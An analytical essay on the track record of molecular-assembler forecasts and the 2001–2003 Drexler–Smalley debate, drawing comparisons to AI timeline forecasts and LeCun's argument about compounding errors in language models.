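In 1995 *Wired* asked five specialists when the first molecular assembler would arrive. The chemist Richard Smalley said 2000, the chemist Robert Birge 2005, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall 2010, Drexler 2015 and the materials scientist Donald Brenner 2025. The mean was 2011. Smalley gave the earliest date, but six years later he began arguing in public that assemblers could never work. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been picturing a much simpler device than Drexler's.

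In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then about twenty, wrote that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel 2022) quotes his reasoning. He started from a graph of the smallest things people could manipulate, which he remembered reaching the scale of atoms in about 2035. He then moved the date 25 years earlier because of recent laboratory news, including IBM's logo in xenon atoms and microscope probes that had just formed chemical bonds. He did not estimate how many years each result saved. He also mentioned that Drexler's rough estimate at the time was 2013, so his guess was not independent of Drexler's.

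The most careful attempt to separate the possible routes came from the nanotechnology writer Chris Phoenix. Phoenix (2002), in *Ten-Year Assembler Timeline and Weather Forecast*, began by saying that nobody could give a sensible timeline, because many of the likely causes of delay had nothing to do with technology. He then considered who might build an assembler:

- A government in a hurry could hire 10,000 or more researchers, spend a few billion dollars and try many solutions to each problem in parallel. Phoenix thought this might take as little as five to eight years.
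- A company would wait until a project costing $100 million looked reasonably sure to succeed in under three years. Pulling a number "out of the air", as he put it, Phoenix allowed ten years for the necessary tools to mature and five more for someone to make a convincing business case.
- If neither happened, general progress in chemistry and fabrication would make assemblers easy enough for a small team within thirty years, or forty at the most.

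In his summary, Phoenix combined these into a single forecast that an assembler might come in less than ten years, likely in fifteen, and almost certainly within thirty. He had started by denying that a date could be set, yet ended nearly certain of the thirty-year limit. The fifteen-year figure was, by his own account, a guess.

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle wrote in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that an assembler was plausible in one to two decades. They reported that most estimates ran from one to four decades and that a minority of knowledgeable observers expected longer. They also warned that, as in mountain climbing, seeing the summit does not mean it is near. In 2005 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who bases his forecasts on exponential trends in technology, named 2025 as the most likely year for advanced nanotechnology to appear. The science historian James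 Burke wrote in 2013 that kits for making a "nano-fabricator" would be distributed worldwide in 2040. He expected everyone to have one by 2042 because each machine could copy itself.

| Made in | Forecaster | Date for the technology | Years ahead | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Drexler | 1996 to 2036 | 10 to 50 | Ten years left |
| 1992 | Drexler, to the Senate | About 2007 | 15 | Passed |
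| 1993 | Drexler, in *Wired* | About 2015 | 22 | Passed |
| 1994 | Drexler, for planning | 2004 (threats), 2014 (benefits) | 10 and 20 | Both passed |
| 1995 | *Wired* panel | 2000 to 2025, mean 2011 | 5 to 30 | All passed |
| 1999 | Yudkowsky | By 2010 | 11 at most | Passed |
| 2002 | Phoenix | Likely 2017, almost certainly by 2032 | 15 and 30 | First passed, second open |
| 2004 | Freitas and Merkle | 2014 to 2024 | 10 to 20 | Passed |
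| 2005 | Kurzweil | 2025 | 20 | Passed |
| 2013 | Burke | 2040 to 2042 | 27 to 29 | Open |

Between 1992 and 2005, forecasters kept placing the assembler about fifteen or twenty years ahead. The Foresight Institute itself noticed the pattern, and asked in 2018 whether the technology would always appear to be about 20 years away. Twenty years is a comfortable distance for a forecaster because it is soon enough to matter to the audience but leaves time for someone to solve the problems that nobody can solve yet.

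People may also pick dates that they hope to live to see. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, quoted in Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013), recalled a 1993 talk by his former postdoctoral student Pattie Maes. She had collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and plotted them against the year in which each predictor would turn seventy. According to Brooks, the years all matched. The same hope could have affected the assembler dates, since many enthusiasts expected nanotechnology to cure ageing. But it does not explain them very well, because Yudkowsky chose a year in which he would be about thirty, and Drexler, born in 1955, chose one in which he would be sixty.

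### Scoring the dates

No assembler existed by December 2026, so every forecast for an earlier year was too early. Judging how badly the forecasters did is harder, because almost none gave probabilities. Someone who said "2015" may have been nearly certain of that year, or may only have thought the technology was as likely to arrive before it as after it.

Suppose that each member of the *Wired* panel meant the second of these. A well-judged date of this kind should turn out too early half the time, so five independent ones would all be too early only once in 32 tries. But the panel members were forecasting the same event, and if assemblers are very hard to build, all five dates were bound to be too early. The five misses are therefore much closer to one failure than to five. The size of the miss is more informative than the number of misses. The panel expected to wait 16 years on average,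 and after 31 years there is still no assembler.

The panel also gave dates for the first commercial product of nanotechnology, but how well they score depends on what "nanotechnology" means. In the early 2000s, shops sold sunscreen containing nanoparticles and trousers with a stain-resistant nanoscale finish, so anyone who had predicted a product by 2005 could claim success. If the product had to come from a machine that positions reactive molecules, the same prediction failed, and companies still sell no such product in 2026. The meaning of "nanotechnology" was shifting towards the broader sense at the time, so a forecaster could easily get credit for a correct prediction while being wrong about the technology. The panel's assembler dates are more useful for scoring because products like sunscreen clearly don't count as assemblers.

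Forecasters could have checked themselves sooner if they had also predicted smaller steps. Phoenix did so almost in passing in 2002, when researchers had just announced that they had made polio virus from scratch. He expected the first bacterium built from scratch within four years. In 2010, Craig Venter's institute put a synthetic genome into an existing bacterial cell, but the rest of the cell was not synthetic. A reader could have seen by 2006 that Phoenix expected progress too soon, eleven years before his "likely" date for the assembler.

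### Dates that assumed a programme

Some of the forecasts are hard to score because nobody met their conditions. Phoenix forecast five to eight years for a government willing to spend billions of dollars, and no government tried. Gore's question to Drexler also assumed a decade of generous support, but Drexler gave his standard reply, which may not have depended on it. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil, Burke and the *Wired* panel gave dates without any such condition. They were therefore also predicting that somebody would pay for the work, so a lack of funding doesn't excuse a wrong date.

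One explanation for why Drexler's timetable failed is that it needed a government able to repeat the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. On this account, the United States was unusually able, from about 1940 to 1969, to put its most capable people in charge of enormous resources. It lost this ability during the 1970s, once Americans stopped believing that the Soviet Union could conquer them and ordinary politics returned to large projects. Private money could not easily replace government funding, because investors would have had to wait ten or twenty years for a return. Even then the pioneers might have earned little, since the first crude assemblers would mostly have helped people build better ones. Early work on operating systems at IBM and Bell Labs similarly gave those companies little advantage over Microsoft. University researchers could have pursued the idea for fame, but few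 were interested.

This explains well enough why nobody tried, but it does not show that trying would have worked. A simpler explanation is that the basic science was harder than Drexler thought, and there were no profitable products along the way to fund the research. Both explanations fit the missed dates equally well, and only the laboratory record can help us decide between them. Either way, Drexler was wrong to expect that each step would bring immediate rewards and that competition would then drive the work forward.

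### The record of AI forecasts

Early forecasts of AI failed in much the same way. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky expected in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. In 2001 Yudkowsky's institute guessed that its own AI would "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, most probably around 2008 or 2010.

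More recently, forecasters have tended to make the opposite mistake. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 700 machine learning researchers. Taken together, they gave a 50 percent chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the group repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers in late 2023, a little over a year later and after the release of ChatGPT, the date had moved 13 years closer, to 2047.

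The same researchers gave very different answers when asked about occupations instead of tasks. In 2023 they gave machines an even chance of being able to take over every occupation by 2116, 69 years later than their date for every task. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The gap suggests that most of them had no settled timeline in mind and produced one to fit the question, as Drexler did when people kept asking him.

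A revised date doesn't prove that the earlier one was wrong, since the event has not happened. A tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 provides a cleaner test. One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. The median AI expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting competitions, said 2035. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, so the experts were about five years too late and the superforecasters about ten. Adding a decade to either forecast, as the assembler's history might suggest, would have made it less accurate.

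Despite such surprises, many forecasters still expect the larger change to take decades. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Both dates assume that this happens this century. For a forecaster who sees a 20 percent chance that it will not happen by 2100, the median under that assumption is the year in which the overall probability reaches only 40 percent.

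These dates are about as far ahead as Burke's was in 2013, but AI forecasters have been able to check their predictions against many smaller events along the way. They learned from the Olympiad, for example, that they had expected progress to be slower than it was. Assembler forecasters had hardly any such events, so they could keep predicting assemblers the same number of years away for decades without learning whether they were right.

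### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel argued that people should give his estimates no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who has thought about the subject for a long time. He based much of this argument on the two failed forecasts above. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and, unless someone prevented it, to cause human extinction. Garfinkel understands this to be a large part of why Yudkowsky founded his institute, which was meant to build a superintelligence quickly enough to control nanotechnology before someone misused it. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team to succeed within about a decade. Garfinkel sees the nanotechnology forecast as very similar to the later one about misaligned AI, because in both cases Yudkowsky was far more confident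 than most people that a new technology would soon bring disaster.

He added examples that are harder to settle. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement having a few deep insights and writing a program that could improve itself. He thought the team wouldn't need much computing power. Since then, progress in AI has depended heavily on computing power and data, which is closer to what Hanson expected. But Hanson also praised a hand-coded knowledge project that now looks like a dead end.

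Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked bad predictions and that a complete list would make Yudkowsky look better. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes.

Yudkowsky's defenders objected to using the old forecasts. He was about twenty when he made them, and he asks readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. His institute had also called its 2001 date "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding. Critics replied that disowning a prediction does not remove it from a person's record, though learning from it should count in his favour. People disagree about whether Yudkowsky did learn. He has since written about the forecasts of "a certain teenaged futurist", meaning himself, and pointed out that almost nobody he knew in 1999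 attached probabilities to such things. He now avoids naming years, which keeps him from repeating the old mistake but makes his timelines harder to check.

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo made a different objection in the comments on Garfinkel's post. People who work out new ideas in an unfamiliar field will get some of them wrong, he argued, and people with spotless records have mostly never made a large claim. He agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but preferred to correct for that and then still give his general view of the world a lot of weight. Ngo used a funding decision to show how little the correction might matter. Suppose that a project is worthwhile only if certain claims of Yudkowsky's are true, and that Yudkowsky gives them a 90 percent chance and Ngo 10 percent. A funder could halve Yudkowsky's figure for overconfidence, give the result 30 percent of the weight and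 give Ngo's figure the rest:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

The project then looks about twice as valuable as on Ngo's view alone, but a twofold difference seldom decides whether a project gets a grant in such an uncertain field.

Another researcher, Rohin Shah, replied that the factor can be far larger. If AI has a 99.99 percent chance of killing everyone, work to stop a pandemic from causing extinction matters in only one in 10,000 futures. If the chance is below 50 percent, the same work loses less than half its value. Someone dividing money between the two problems needs to know which estimate is closer to the truth.

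Shah's example shows why Yudkowsky's record matters to people who would otherwise adopt his probabilities. His record has less bearing on when AI will arrive, because researchers in the AI Impacts surveys and forecasters in the tournament made their own estimates, which would barely change if his were discounted. Most of them gave later dates than he once did.

### How far one failed case should move an AI forecast

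The same complaint about selection applies to molecular nanotechnology. People who want to cast doubt on AI forecasts can always find a failed prediction in the history of technology. A short calculation with invented numbers shows how much this selection matters.

Suppose a forecaster is unsure how reliable dramatic, dated predictions about technology are. If they are poor, 10 percent of them come true on time, and if they are fair, 50 percent do. The forecaster thinks these two possibilities equally likely. Before looking at any cases, and ignoring everything specific to AI, the chance that an AI prediction comes true on time is

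0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.30

Now the forecaster draws one past prediction at random and finds that it failed. Failure had a 90 percent chance if predictions are poor and a 50 percent chance if they are fair, so by Bayes' rule the probability that they are poor rises to

0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50) = 0.64

The chance for the AI prediction falls from 30 percent to about 24 percent. That is a modest change for a single case.

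If a critic had instead searched a list of ten predictions for one that failed, the forecaster would learn almost nothing from that failure. The probability that at least one of the ten fails is nearly 100 percent if predictions are poor and 99.9 percent if they are fair, so the chance for AI stays at 30 percent. The forecaster would learn much more from the whole list. If eight of the ten had failed, the chance for AI would fall to about 17 percent.

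The assembler is somewhere between a random case and a hand-picked one. Many people bring it up because it failed, but it would be worth studying even if it had succeeded, because some of its forecasters were also early AI forecasters. If it is equally likely to have been chosen for either reason, the chance falls to about 28 percent. Evidence about AI itself, such as a measured rate of progress, could easily outweigh a change of two percentage points.

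People can also reach opposite conclusions about a single forecaster by citing different predictions, even if they cite them accurately. According to *a double feature on the extropians*, in 1995 the computer scientist Nick Szabo, Drexler and five other Extropians gave dates for milestones such as indefinite lifespans and "reproducing asteroid eaters". Drexler did worst of the seven. He had expected assemblers, uploaded minds and the revival of people from cryonic freezing by 2026. Yet in *Engines of Creation* he had also predicted that a worldwide hypertext system would be available within about a decade, and the World Wide Web arrived on schedule.

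The remedy is to choose the cases before knowing how they turned out. Luu, in *futurist predictions*, came close to this by scoring an independently chosen set of futurists, and found that all of them had poor records. Luu had to pick futurists with decent records from memory for comparison, and warned that this could introduce biases. The poor records in the independent set are a better reason for caution about AI dates than the lack of an assembler, at least where a date depends mainly on a futurist's judgement.

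## The Drexler–Smalley exchange

Every forecast of when assemblers would arrive assumed that they were possible. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules), argued that they weren't. He and Drexler debated the question in print from 2001 to 2003. No one has built an assembler since then, which is consistent with Smalley's conclusion but doesn't show that his arguments were sound. Some of them would also have ruled out living cells or ordinary chemistry.

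### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley was less sure in 1997, when Pescovitz interviewed him for *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. He said that a robot building with atoms would need fingers that were smaller than the atoms and could let go of them. He also thought that a typical reaction involves 10 or 20 neighbouring atoms, each of which can move in three directions, so the robot would have to control up to 60 separate motions. But he thought a robot with a catalyst or an enzyme on its fingertip could do the job.

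Four years later he no longer offered one. Under the title of his September 2001 article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, Scientific American printed the question of how soon Drexler's robots would arrive and the reply "The simple answer is never". Smalley argued that a chemical bond depends on the exact positions of all the atoms nearby, so a robot inserting one atom would have to control its neighbours as well. He supposed that it would need an extra arm for each of them. The reaction takes place in a space about a nanometre across, and the fingers would not all fit because they are made of atoms too. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem was that the carried atom would bond to the fingers, so the robot often could not release it in the right place. He described both problems as fundamental and unavoidable. Finney (2001), in the email *Re: SciAm*, copied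 the main passages to an online discussion list and commented that they contained little new for people who already knew Smalley's criticisms.

The article also included a calculation about speed, which *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology* (Bueno, 2004) quotes at length. One robot placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make about 30 grams of a product. But if the robot consisted of a billion atoms, it could copy itself in a second. After a minute of doubling, about 10¹⁸ robots could together make 50 kilograms a second.

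Drexler and seven colleagues, including Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, published a rebuttal the same year. They pointed out that Drexler's technical book, *Nanosystems*, had proposed a million operations a second, a thousandth of the rate Smalley assumed, and that diamondoid machines running at Smalley's rate would quickly overheat. At the slower rate, doubling would take nearly 17 hours instead of a minute. That is still very fast, so the correction matters less to the argument than Drexler and his colleagues implied, though it does suggest that Smalley had not used the book.

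Their answer on fat fingers, which Freitas and Merkle restated in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, was stronger. Many reactions involve only two reactants, so an experimenter can fix one to a surface and move the other with a single tip, as Ho and Lee had already done with a scanning tunnelling microscope. If small molecules proved too hard to handle, ordinary chemistry could make parts of 10 to 100 atoms in bulk, and the machine would only have to join them. "Atomically precise" describes the finished product, which can be made without gripping every atom.

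Drexler and his coauthors responded to Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection by accepting that some reactions would fail in the way he described but denying that all of them would. The ribosome picks up amino acids, joins them and lets go, which it could not do if the problem were fundamental.

The ribosome shows that the problem isn't "fundamental", but it doesn't show that a tool could release its load onto diamond. That has to be worked out for each tool. Merkle and a colleague had done this on paper for a tool that carries a single carbon atom. The machine moves the tool until the carbon bonds to a pair of atoms on a diamond surface, while two bonds still hold it to the tool. Twisting the tool by 90 degrees breaks one of these two bonds, and pulling the tool away breaks the other, leaving the carbon on the surface. Quantum calculations supported each step, but nobody had performed the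 operation.

### The letters of 2003

Drexler sent Smalley an open letter in April 2003, with copies to several dozen researchers, officials and journalists. He wrote that he had always proposed to position reactive molecules and that, like enzymes and ribosomes, assemblers "neither have nor need" a separate finger for each atom. His technical work supports this claim, but his popular writing had been looser. *Engines of Creation* promised that assemblers would bond atoms in almost any stable pattern, and a reader who remembered that could easily have pictured the design Smalley attacked.

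Drexler ended the letter by quoting Smalley, who had said in 2000 that when scientists call something possible, they probably underestimate how long it will take, and when they call it impossible, they are probably wrong. Drexler quoted the remark for its point about impossibility, but its point about underestimating time fits his own forecast dates rather well.

Drexler wrote again in July because Smalley's promised reply had not come. The reply appeared on December 1, 2003, when *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, reprinted the April letter with three new ones as a cover story headed *Nanotechnology*.

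Smalley began by apologising for any offence. He wrote that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his work in nanotechnology, and that he was pleased Drexler agreed with him about fingers. He then argued that placing a molecule would take even more fingers than placing a single atom, because there are more atoms to control. This repeats the mistake the rebuttal had identified, because the atoms inside a molecule are bonded and move together.

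Drexler had compared assemblers to enzymes and ribosomes in one respect, the lack of fingers. Smalley next took up this comparison, and understood it to mean that assemblers would use something like enzymes as tools. He asked where the tools would come from, whether there was a living cell inside the robot, how the robot would pick out the enzyme it needed, and how it would detect a damaged one. These are sensible questions about a wet, cell-like robot, but Drexler had not proposed one. Bueno makes the same mistake when he writes that Drexler acknowledged that assemblers would use enzymes and ribosomes.

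Drexler's second letter also did little to address his opponent's main question. It answered Smalley's questions about damage and control by explaining that a nanofactory would contain "no enzymes, no living cells, no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots", and by describing its computers, conveyors and spare parts. But Smalley had mainly asked what kind of chemistry could give a dry tool the selectivity of an enzyme, and Drexler gave this only a few general sentences. He wrote that groups of atoms fixed beside the reaction site could imitate the effects of a solvent or a catalyst, and that holding the reactants in position would keep them away from most of the wrong partners. He referred Smalley to *Nanosystems* for the analysis and did not work through any reactions.

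Smalley complained that Drexler had "walked out of the room" in which they were to discuss real chemistry. He concluded that Drexler, by not providing a working strategy, had implicitly agreed that the idea could not work. That doesn't follow, since Drexler may have left a strategy out of his magazine letter only because he thought his book had covered it. Neither man discussed the most specific piece of chemistry in the feature, a drawing printed beside the letters of a carbon-placing reaction like Merkle's.

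### Whether enzymes need water

In his final letter, Smalley wrote that any enzyme-like tool would need a liquid around it, which for known enzymes must be water. He argued that an assembler with such tools could make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology", and that an assembler working without water would depend on chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

Smalley was wrong that enzymes work only in water. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* cites a 1984 paper in *Science* by Zaks and Klibanov, who found that many enzymes also work in dry organic solvents. Some can act on vapours, with no liquid present.

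But enzymes often work much less well in organic solvents than in water. *Optimising biocatalyst design for obtaining high transesterification activity by α-chymotrypsin* gives the efficiency of the enzyme subtilisin as 5,940, in the usual units, when it splits an ester in water. When it converts the same ester into a different one in the organic solvent hexane, its efficiency is 0.104, about 57,000 times lower. The two reactions are different, so the solvent may not account for the whole gap. Adlercreutz (2008), in *Fundamentals of Biocatalysis in Neat Organic Solvents*, reports that careful preparation can often bring an enzyme's activity close to its level in water.

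Stiffness seems to cause much of the loss. *Increasing importance of protein flexibility in designing biocatalytic processes* reports that enzymes become very rigid in nearly dry solvents, which makes them tough but inefficient. One fat-splitting enzyme survived 100°C. Most enzymes also need a few remaining water molecules, but *Graphene oxide enabled long-term enzymatic transesterification in an anhydrous gas flux* describes an exception. An enzyme held in a light, porous solid kept 67 percent of its peak activity in gas containing no water, while the same enzyme showed no activity as a freeze-dried powder.

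So an enzyme-like tool does not have to work in water. But the enzymes in these experiments made esters, such as a perfume ingredient, and a tool for building diamond or silicon is a much larger step. As Drexler pointed out, chemists make diamond, silicon and metals without water, so dry chemistry as a whole was already familiar. They make these materials in bulk, though, without choosing where each atom goes. The exchange left open whether mechanical positioning could supply the selectivity that an enzyme gets from its shape.

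### Guiding a reaction along its path

Smalley's last letter also contained a more careful version of the fingers objection. Describing the arrangement of 20 reacting atoms takes 60 numbers, three for each atom's position, and every arrangement has an energy. A reaction is a path through this 60-dimensional space from one low-energy arrangement to another. A robot arm can push in only a few directions, so Smalley concluded that it could not steer the atoms along the right path and would usually cause a different reaction from the intended one.

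The most useful reply came from Richard Jones, who doubted Drexler's machines for other reasons. In *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?*, on his blog Soft Machines, he pointed out that nobody steers the atoms when a chemist heats two chemicals in a flask either. The energy landscape guides them. It usually has a simple shape, with a deep valley for the starting materials, another for the product, and a pass between them. Climbing the surrounding mountains takes so much energy that the atoms almost always go over the pass. Fixing one reactant to a surface and holding the other makes the landscape even simpler. Jones wrote that if Smalley's argument were right, conventional chemistry would be impossible too.

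Jones also described an experiment of the kind that Smalley's argument seemed to exclude. In 2000 Hla and colleagues used a microscope tip to join fragments of two iodobenzene molecules into one molecule of biphenyl. Jones cautioned that the experimenters worked at 20 kelvin, presumably to keep the molecules still, and that they had to pass electrons between the tip and the molecules as well as push the fragments together.

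This answers Smalley's general claim, but an individual reaction can still go wrong. Jones assumed a sensible starting point and a stable product. If an unwanted reaction has an energy barrier almost as low as the intended one's, it will sometimes happen instead and produce the wrong molecule. To meet Drexler's more demanding error rates at room temperature, the barrier to every unwanted reaction would have to be around 0.7 electronvolts higher than the barrier to the intended one. Chemists can only find out which reactions meet that condition by studying particular molecules.

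### How many reactions would work

Drexler had said that if some conditions give the wrong product, an engineer should choose other conditions or another product. Smalley answered that he had never seen a convincing argument that the reactions that work reliably would make up more than "a very, very short list". This was his best point because it did not depend on fingers or water and it put the burden of proof on the person proposing the machine.

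Drexler's letter lists metals, semiconductors, diamond, nanotubes and the products of organic synthesis. Chemists already made all of these, but hardly any by holding molecules in position, so the list doesn't answer Smalley's question. Freitas and Merkle could cite calculations for several tools, as well as a growing number of microscope experiments. But nobody had counted how many of the reactions needed for a working assembler had been shown to be reliable, and Smalley did not say how short the list of such reactions would be.

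A short list of reactions might also be enough. The ribosome repeats essentially one reaction with about 20 building blocks, yet a chain of 100 blocks can have about 10¹³⁰ different sequences. An assembler that could do a few reactions extremely reliably might build many things from carbon and hydrogen. It would still fall far short of a machine that can make almost anything, so Smalley's point did more damage to the promise in *Engines of Creation* than to the idea of a useful assembler.

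### What would have settled the dispute

The letters contain no arrival date for molecular nanotechnology. Smalley had told Pescovitz in 1997 that there was no sensible way of telling when the field would take off, and his "never" of 2001 was a claim about possibility. Other people did give dates. Kurzweil, in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that molecular assembly would be helping to fight poverty and disease by the 2020s. Freitas and Merkle based their date on an odd analogy. Engineers had taken 45 years to get from the first hand-operated self-copying machine to the first automatic one. Biologists had assembled living amoebas by hand from parts of other amoebas in the early 1970s, so Freitas and Merkle added 45 years and predicted the first assembler or nanofactory for 2015 to 2019. The amoeba work gives no reason to expect the same interval for machines made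 of diamond.

Neither man proposed an experiment that would have changed his mind. Drexler asked for an independent scientific review, and in 2004 The New Atlantis called on the government to reinstate a feasibility study of molecular manufacturing. Reviewers could have checked calculations, but finding out which reactions work would have required experiments.

Drexler and Smalley could have agreed on a test by picking ten reactions that a diamond-building machine would need, writing down how often a microscope tip must succeed at each, and asking a laboratory to try them. Success at most of the ten would have been strong evidence against Smalley's very short list, and repeated failure would have forced Drexler to name different reactions. Experimenters were still working on such questions in 2026.

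### What the two men feared

Smalley worried that frightening stories would turn the public against nanotechnology. The computer scientist Bill Joy had warned about self-copying machines in *Wired* in 2000, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* followed in 2002. Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots* quotes Smalley calling such machines "an impossible, childish fantasy". In his last letter, he told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He described a talk he gave to about 700 school students near Houston. The students had written essays beforehand, and nearly half of the 30 he read assumed that self-copying nanobots were possible.

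Drexler, by contrast, expected a backlash if scientists calmed the public by falsely claiming that molecular manufacturing was impossible. He thought the claim would eventually collapse and hurt the researchers who had relied on it. He also feared falling behind rivals, and wrote that in a competitive world, failing to develop molecular manufacturing would be "equivalent to unilateral disarmament". Smalley did not respond to that argument, but falling behind would have mattered only if the technology could work.

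Both men had a stake in the dispute. Smalley was a leading champion of the federal nanotechnology programme, and Drexler chaired the Foresight Institute, which was devoted to the idea Smalley was attacking. The institute accused Smalley of protecting a programme that paid for his research. These motives aren't evidence of who was right about the chemistry, but they may explain why neither man settled for saying that assemblers would be very hard to build and that nobody knew how long it would take. That answer would have been less reassuring than Smalley's claim that assemblers were impossible, and it would have made the subject seem less urgent than Drexler's claim that they were feasible.

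### How scholars have read the exchange

Bueno, a philosopher, considers the exchange a case of incommensurability, a term from the philosophy of science for views that share no standard for judging between them. He finds this at three levels. Drexler used mechanical theories, while Smalley used chemical ones. They pictured different things when they wrote "assembler". They also disagreed about method, since Drexler thought a theoretical design consistent with physical law could establish possibility, while Smalley wanted effects that someone could produce and control in a laboratory.

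Bueno then notes that Drexler and Smalley both accepted that nobody could build an assembler without suitable microscopes and similar equipment. Bueno concludes that Smalley's demand for detectable results is the better approach, although he says this does not prove Smalley's criticisms correct.

Bueno's account explains well why the letters are so frustrating to read, but it exaggerates how far apart Drexler and Smalley were. Both men accepted the same quantum mechanics and agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry. Jones judged one of the central arguments using textbook chemistry that neither side would reject. It is also doubtful that the need for instruments justifies Smalley's demand. Engineers will need instruments to build a device, but that doesn't mean nobody can show the device is possible before the instruments exist. Well before anyone launched a rocket into orbit, physicists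 could calculate that one would get there. Smalley's standard is more useful for predicting when a device will be built, because laboratory results show how much work remains.

Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, put more of the responsibility on the magazines. They describe the exchange as "boundary work", meaning an effort to decide whose research counts as part of a field and who may speak for it. Drexler and Smalley both did this, but so did the editors, who turned a complicated set of uncertainties into two opposed positions that would attract readers. The *Nanotechnology* feature supports this account. The question in its introduction is whether assemblers are "physically possible", which calls for a yes or a no and leaves out cost, difficulty and time. According to Kaplan and Radin, the resulting controversy influenced policy and research agendas.

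Bensaude-Vincent (2004), in *Two Cultures of Nanotechnology?*, notes that Drexler and his opponents both took inspiration from living things and described them as machines, but had very different ideas of what a machine is. This difference fits the confusion over enzymes, which Drexler saw as evidence that machinery can do chemistry and Smalley saw as evidence that chemistry requires much more than machinery.

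### Compounding errors in language models

In 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a comparable argument about language models. These programs write an answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), choosing each with the earlier ones in view. Suppose that every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that these errors are independent. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then

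P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 percent per token, a 100-token answer is correct 37 percent of the time, and a 1,000-token answer only 0.004 percent of the time. LeCun concluded that this kind of model could not be made reliable without a major redesign.

The argument is clearer than Smalley's, because it names a quantity and predicts how failures should grow. The usual reply is that a system can notice its mistakes and correct them. Suppose that a check catches a share c of the errors, and the system repeats any step that fails the check. The rate of errors that get through is then roughly

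e × (1 − c)

If the check catches 99 percent of errors, the rate falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000, and the chance of getting through 1,000 steps rises from 0.004 percent to about 90 percent. If it catches only half of them, the chance stays below 1 percent. The disagreement is therefore about how well the system can detect its own mistakes. A program that writes software can run it to test whether it works, and a proof checker can test each line of a proof. Advice about a career or foreign policy has no such test, and a model may overlook an error for the same reason it made the error. LeCun's argument is strongest for work that can't be tested in this way.

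Whether the formula holds also depends on how e is defined. If e is the rate at which a model writes something wrong, the formula fails whenever the model can correct itself later. If e counts only mistakes that can't be repaired later, the formula is nearly true by definition, but e still has to be measured and may be tiny. For example, if the formula holds and a model succeeds half the time on a task that takes 100,000 tokens, it makes an unrepaired error only about once in 144,000 tokens. By early 2026, models were completing software tasks that take people hours, so either their unrepaired errors had become extremely rare or the formula did not describe these models.

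LeCun could fairly answer that training models to check their work and giving them outside tools count as the redesign he asked for. That answer might save his argument but would make it much less useful to a forecaster, because developers added these methods within a few years to models that still write one token after another. Smalley's enzyme on the fingertip protected his argument in a similar way. In both cases the critic had found a problem with the simplest version of a method, and a forecaster needed to know how hard the problem would be to fix.

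### What an impossibility argument needs

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that one workable design is enough to prove a technology feasible, while proving it impossible requires ruling out every design, including those nobody has thought of. Mathematicians can sometimes do this. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. His proof covers all programs because it defines exactly what a program is. Arguments about machines or AI systems seldom meet that standard, though some come much closer than others.

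A good argument addresses what people plan to build. Smalley's argument about a many-fingered robot fails this test, but LeCun did describe the models that companies were selling. A good argument also must not rule out things that already exist. The ribosome refutes the claim that sticky fingers are a fundamental problem, and every successful reaction in a flask counts against the claim that atoms need steering. LeCun's formula has a similar problem with human authors. Someone who gets one word in a hundred wrong would finish a 300-word page without a mistake only about one time in twenty, but authors reread and editors correct, so publishers still print clean books.

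An impossibility argument is stronger if it includes a number that somebody can measure. Smalley's "very, very short list" of reactions would have carried more weight if he had said that fewer than five would ever work 99 percent of the time. With a limit like that, experimenters know what result would prove the critic wrong. The critic should also explain why each obvious repair would fail. Otherwise the argument shows at most that the technology is difficult, which justifies a later forecast date but not a forecast of "never".

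A weak argument from an eminent expert may still deserve some weight, because the expert may know more than they put into the argument. Freitas and Merkle quote Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman in 1945 that the atomic bomb would never go off and that he spoke "as an expert in explosives". They chose this example because Leahy was wrong, so it doesn't show how often eminent experts are wrong.

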